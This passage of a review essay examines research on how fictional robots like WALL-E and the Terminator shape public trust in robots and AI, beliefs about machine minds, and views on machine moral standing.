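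The measures are too different for these results to really conflict with Banks's, though they look like the reverse. In Banks's study, sympathy for characters went with trust but not with people's descriptions of robots. Here, students could score high on clarity by feeling able to name chores for a care robot, and they had just watched a film about one. Appel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel that gives better evidence about feelings. People who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it.

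*Valenced media effects on robot-related attitudes and mental models* (Stein and Banks, 2023) came closest to testing the survey's questions by experiment. It compared the effects of positive and negative portrayals of robots. Many of the participants' beliefs and attitudes did not change, but the portrayals slightly changed people's mental models of humanoid robots and the social distance they wanted to keep from them. Portrayals can therefore affect ideas as well as feelings. Banks's survey may have missed the effect on ideas because its coding recorded only whether a person mentioned a topic.

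Stein and Banks prefer to explain such effects as parasocial contact, meaning one-sided contact with a member of another group through media. This extends the older idea that meeting members of another group can reduce prejudice against the whole group. Cultivation theory is mainly about how much people watch, whereas parasocial contact also includes whether the encounter was pleasant or hostile. It also treats the robot as a social partner from an unfamiliar group, which Stein and Banks think is closer to how people deal with modern robots. The survey results fit this view fairly well, because sympathy for characters predicted trust in Ray and the number of characters did not. However, the test of the number included too few people to provide much evidence.

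The evidence is stronger for human groups. *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* (Schiappa, 2023) summarizes a meta-analysis of 79 studies in which positive contact through media was associated with less prejudice (r = −.23) and negative contact with more (r = .31). Both correlations are at least twice the average in cultivation research. Finding the characters likable or trustworthy also predicted lower prejudice, much as sympathy in Banks's survey predicted trust. But a character from a human minority represents real people, and viewers can learn something true about them. Because C-3PO is an actor in a costume, we can't assume that liking him will carry over to real machines as strongly.

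### Whether the shortcut holds up

Banks explained the survey result by a heuristic in which people rely on a warm feeling instead of careful judgment. Banks (2024) later tested a related idea in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*. When people first encounter a robot, they may form one quick impression of its mind, morality and trustworthiness instead of judging each separately. Banks called this the moral mind heuristic. It could explain why the people who trusted Ray more in the earlier survey also tended to attribute more feeling to it.

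In the first of three studies, 422 US residents watched a video of a RoboThespian, again called Ray but now with a female face and voice. Before the video, each person read a statement that affirmed or denied one quality of the robot, such as its intelligence or trustworthiness. They then rated how far they agreed that Ray has a mind, is capable of morality, can experience pain and is trustworthy. All four ratings correlated with one another, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.51. Affirming statements raised the ratings and denials lowered them, but which quality the statement addressed made no significant difference (p = 0.058). Banks concluded that the four judgments rise and fall together.

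The correlations support this, but the last test does not, because it averages over affirmations and denials. If a statement about pain had changed only the ratings of pain, the rises and falls would have canceled out and the test would still have shown no effect. Each rating was highest when the statement had affirmed that quality and lowest when it had denied it. People seem to form a general impression of the robot and still be able to adjust one part of it more than the others.

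The second study tested whether a media message could strengthen the impression. Some of the 400 participants saw a fake cover of *Popular Science* with headlines about good and decent robots, including one about a "Wall-E Experiment," and the rest saw a fashion magazine cover. They then watched either the robot or a woman who gave nearly the same speech in the same stiff manner. The robot's average across the four judgments was 2.83 out of 7 after the fashion cover and 2.99 after the robot headlines, a very small gain from a nearly explicit message that robots are good.

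People who gave higher ratings also wanted to keep less distance from Ray, as Banks had predicted. Banks had also expected the four judgments to correlate more strongly for the robot than for the woman, but they correlated slightly more strongly for the woman. The pattern may therefore have little to do with robots. People may instead tend to think well or badly of whoever they are judging.

The third study repeated the second in a laboratory with 42 students, about half of whom met the robot in person. The average rating was again 2.99, but none of the correlations between the four judgments of the robot was significant, and the magazine cover made no difference. The small sample explains some of this. With about 21 people, a correlation must reach roughly 0.43 to be significant, and some in the second study were as low as 0.24. The participants were also different, since two-thirds studied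 information science. The robot was distracting too, and students often mentioned its hissing air-driven muscles and its stare.

Banks suggests that people may respond to a robot on video as they would to a character in a story, but may have no such habit with a robot in the same room. If so, this also limits what can be concluded from the earlier survey, because everyone in it saw Ray on video. The link between sympathy and trust could then partly be a link between feelings about two on-screen robots.

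### From robots to AI

Robots are among the first things people associate with AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 US adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 29 percent mentioned robots and 11 percent mentioned science fiction, with *The Terminator* the most common example. Attitudes toward robots can also carry over to AI. Küster and colleagues (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube*, found that exposure to advanced robots influenced attitudes toward future AI.

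Yet people who watched more science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI overall. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, and viewing did not predict whether their support had risen or fallen. People whose first thought about AI was a fictional one were only 0.03 points less supportive on a five-point scale, and the margin of error rules out a gap of more than about 0.15 points. This null result is much firmer than Banks's for character recall because it rests on nearly 1,600 people.

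Watching science fiction made a difference in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted later support of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Among fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends and family and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favorable to AI, made the friendly fictional machines seem more believable, and that conversations tended to dwell on the menacing ones. They didn't measure what people talked about, and all the combinations together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support.

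The results were different for mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a human mind into a computer. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 US adults, each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for developing the technology, on a five-point scale. Heavier viewers were not significantly more likely to think that anyone would develop it. The difference from AI may arise because nobody has experienced mind uploading, so stories could have more influence on people's views. But people who like the idea may also seek out stories about it, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot show which explanation is right.

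### What people can picture and what they expect

Fiction may influence people in ways that don't show up in their general support for a technology. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

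Students easily described bad futures, such as uprisings and machine dictatorships, though about a third of them sometimes just named a film such as *The Matrix* and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare or robots that do the housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and attribute it to the shortage of fiction about good futures. That may be part of the reason, but a catastrophe also has a plot, which makes it easier to tell as a story than a world in which things go well. The interviews can't show how much easier disasters would be to describe if nobody had ever seen a film about them.

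Students who could picture a robot uprising did not necessarily expect one. Most thought the films exaggerate a real problem, and those who accepted that the worst scenarios might happen usually put them 100 to 200 years away. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided. Counting how many people mention the Terminator in a survey would therefore overstate how many fear a robot uprising.

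The interviews also show that Banks's measure of character recall could miss much of science fiction's influence. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being prompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Some knew the stories from jokes and conversations. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Asking such a person to name characters they remember may reveal very little of that influence, and asking how many hours of science fiction they watch would reveal even less.

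### When people have used AI themselves

Banks's argument concerns people who know robots mainly from the media, and fewer and fewer people know AI mainly that way. Vicsek and Pinter did half of their interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. Many students in the first group had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and relied mainly on science fiction to think about where AI might lead. Many in the second group had used ChatGPT or similar programs and started from that experience. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. The assumption that machines could never be creative, which was common in the first group, had largely disappeared.

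The two groups were different people, and news about AI had also changed greatly between the two studies, so chatbot use may not be the whole cause of the shift. Still, one would expect such a shift if fiction matters most when people have no other information. *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* (2021) similarly suggests that meeting a robot, or hearing about someone else's meeting with one, might bring attitudes closer to reality than science fiction does.

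Some students thought their experience with chatbots showed that the films were exaggerated, but others found the films more believable now that a machine could hold a fluent conversation. Using a chatbot teaches people much more about what it can do for them today than about whether a machine could have feelings or what far more capable systems would do, so fiction may keep more of its influence on those last two questions. Findings about film characters also may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot answers back and talking to one therefore isn't parasocial contact.

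### Moral standing

The abilities people see in a machine affect how they think others should treat it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read short descriptions of an AI. The descriptions presented it as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more than describing it as autonomous to increase people's moral consideration for AI (their sense that its interests count), while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening.

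This makes the small link between sympathy and perceived feeling in Banks's survey more interesting than the link with trust. If stories lead people to see more feeling in machines, they may also lead people to think machines deserve better treatment. But Pauketat and colleagues told participants directly that an AI was sentient. In Banks's survey, a one-point rise in sympathy for WALL-E goes with a far smaller change in what people believe about Ray, and nobody has shown that such a small change affects people's moral views.

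Banks warned that people have often denied personhood to those they see as able to act but not to feel, and the sample as a whole leaned toward seeing Ray this way. The experiments by Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from denying feeling rather than from recognizing ability, since describing an AI as autonomous also raised moral consideration somewhat and led people to see it as more sentient.

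Scholars disagree about whether denying moral standing to a robot is a mistake, and Banks cites both sides. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should build robots as tools and treat them as such. Bryson holds a robot's owners and makers responsible for what it does, and thinks that treating the robot as a person lets them escape that responsibility and takes care and resources away from human beings. The philosopher David Gunkel thinks that people should seriously consider rights for robots. Gunkel doubts that anyone can settle the matter by first proving what goes on inside a machine, since nobody can observe another mind directly, and gives more weight to how people and robots relate.

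If moral standing depends partly on relationships, as Gunkel holds, then the sympathy for robots found in the survey matters in itself. For Bryson, the same sympathy is a reason to design robots that don't invite it. Banks's later paper raises a similar concern about design. A household robot that warns people it could break if they mistreat it might lead them to trust it and think it has a mind, which some ethicists would consider deceptive if the robot has no inner life.

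Many people hold instead that moral standing depends on whether a being can feel, and public opinion cannot settle that. Pauketat and colleagues report that many laypeople believe sentient AI already exists or will exist before 2030. Experts agree that it doesn't exist yet, though most think it possible. In Banks's survey, the participants who gave Ray the lowest scores for feeling were probably the most accurate, but giving the same scores to a machine that did feel would be a serious error. A film like *WALL-E* could make viewers more sympathetic to either machine, so their added sympathy would not be evidence that a machine can suffer.
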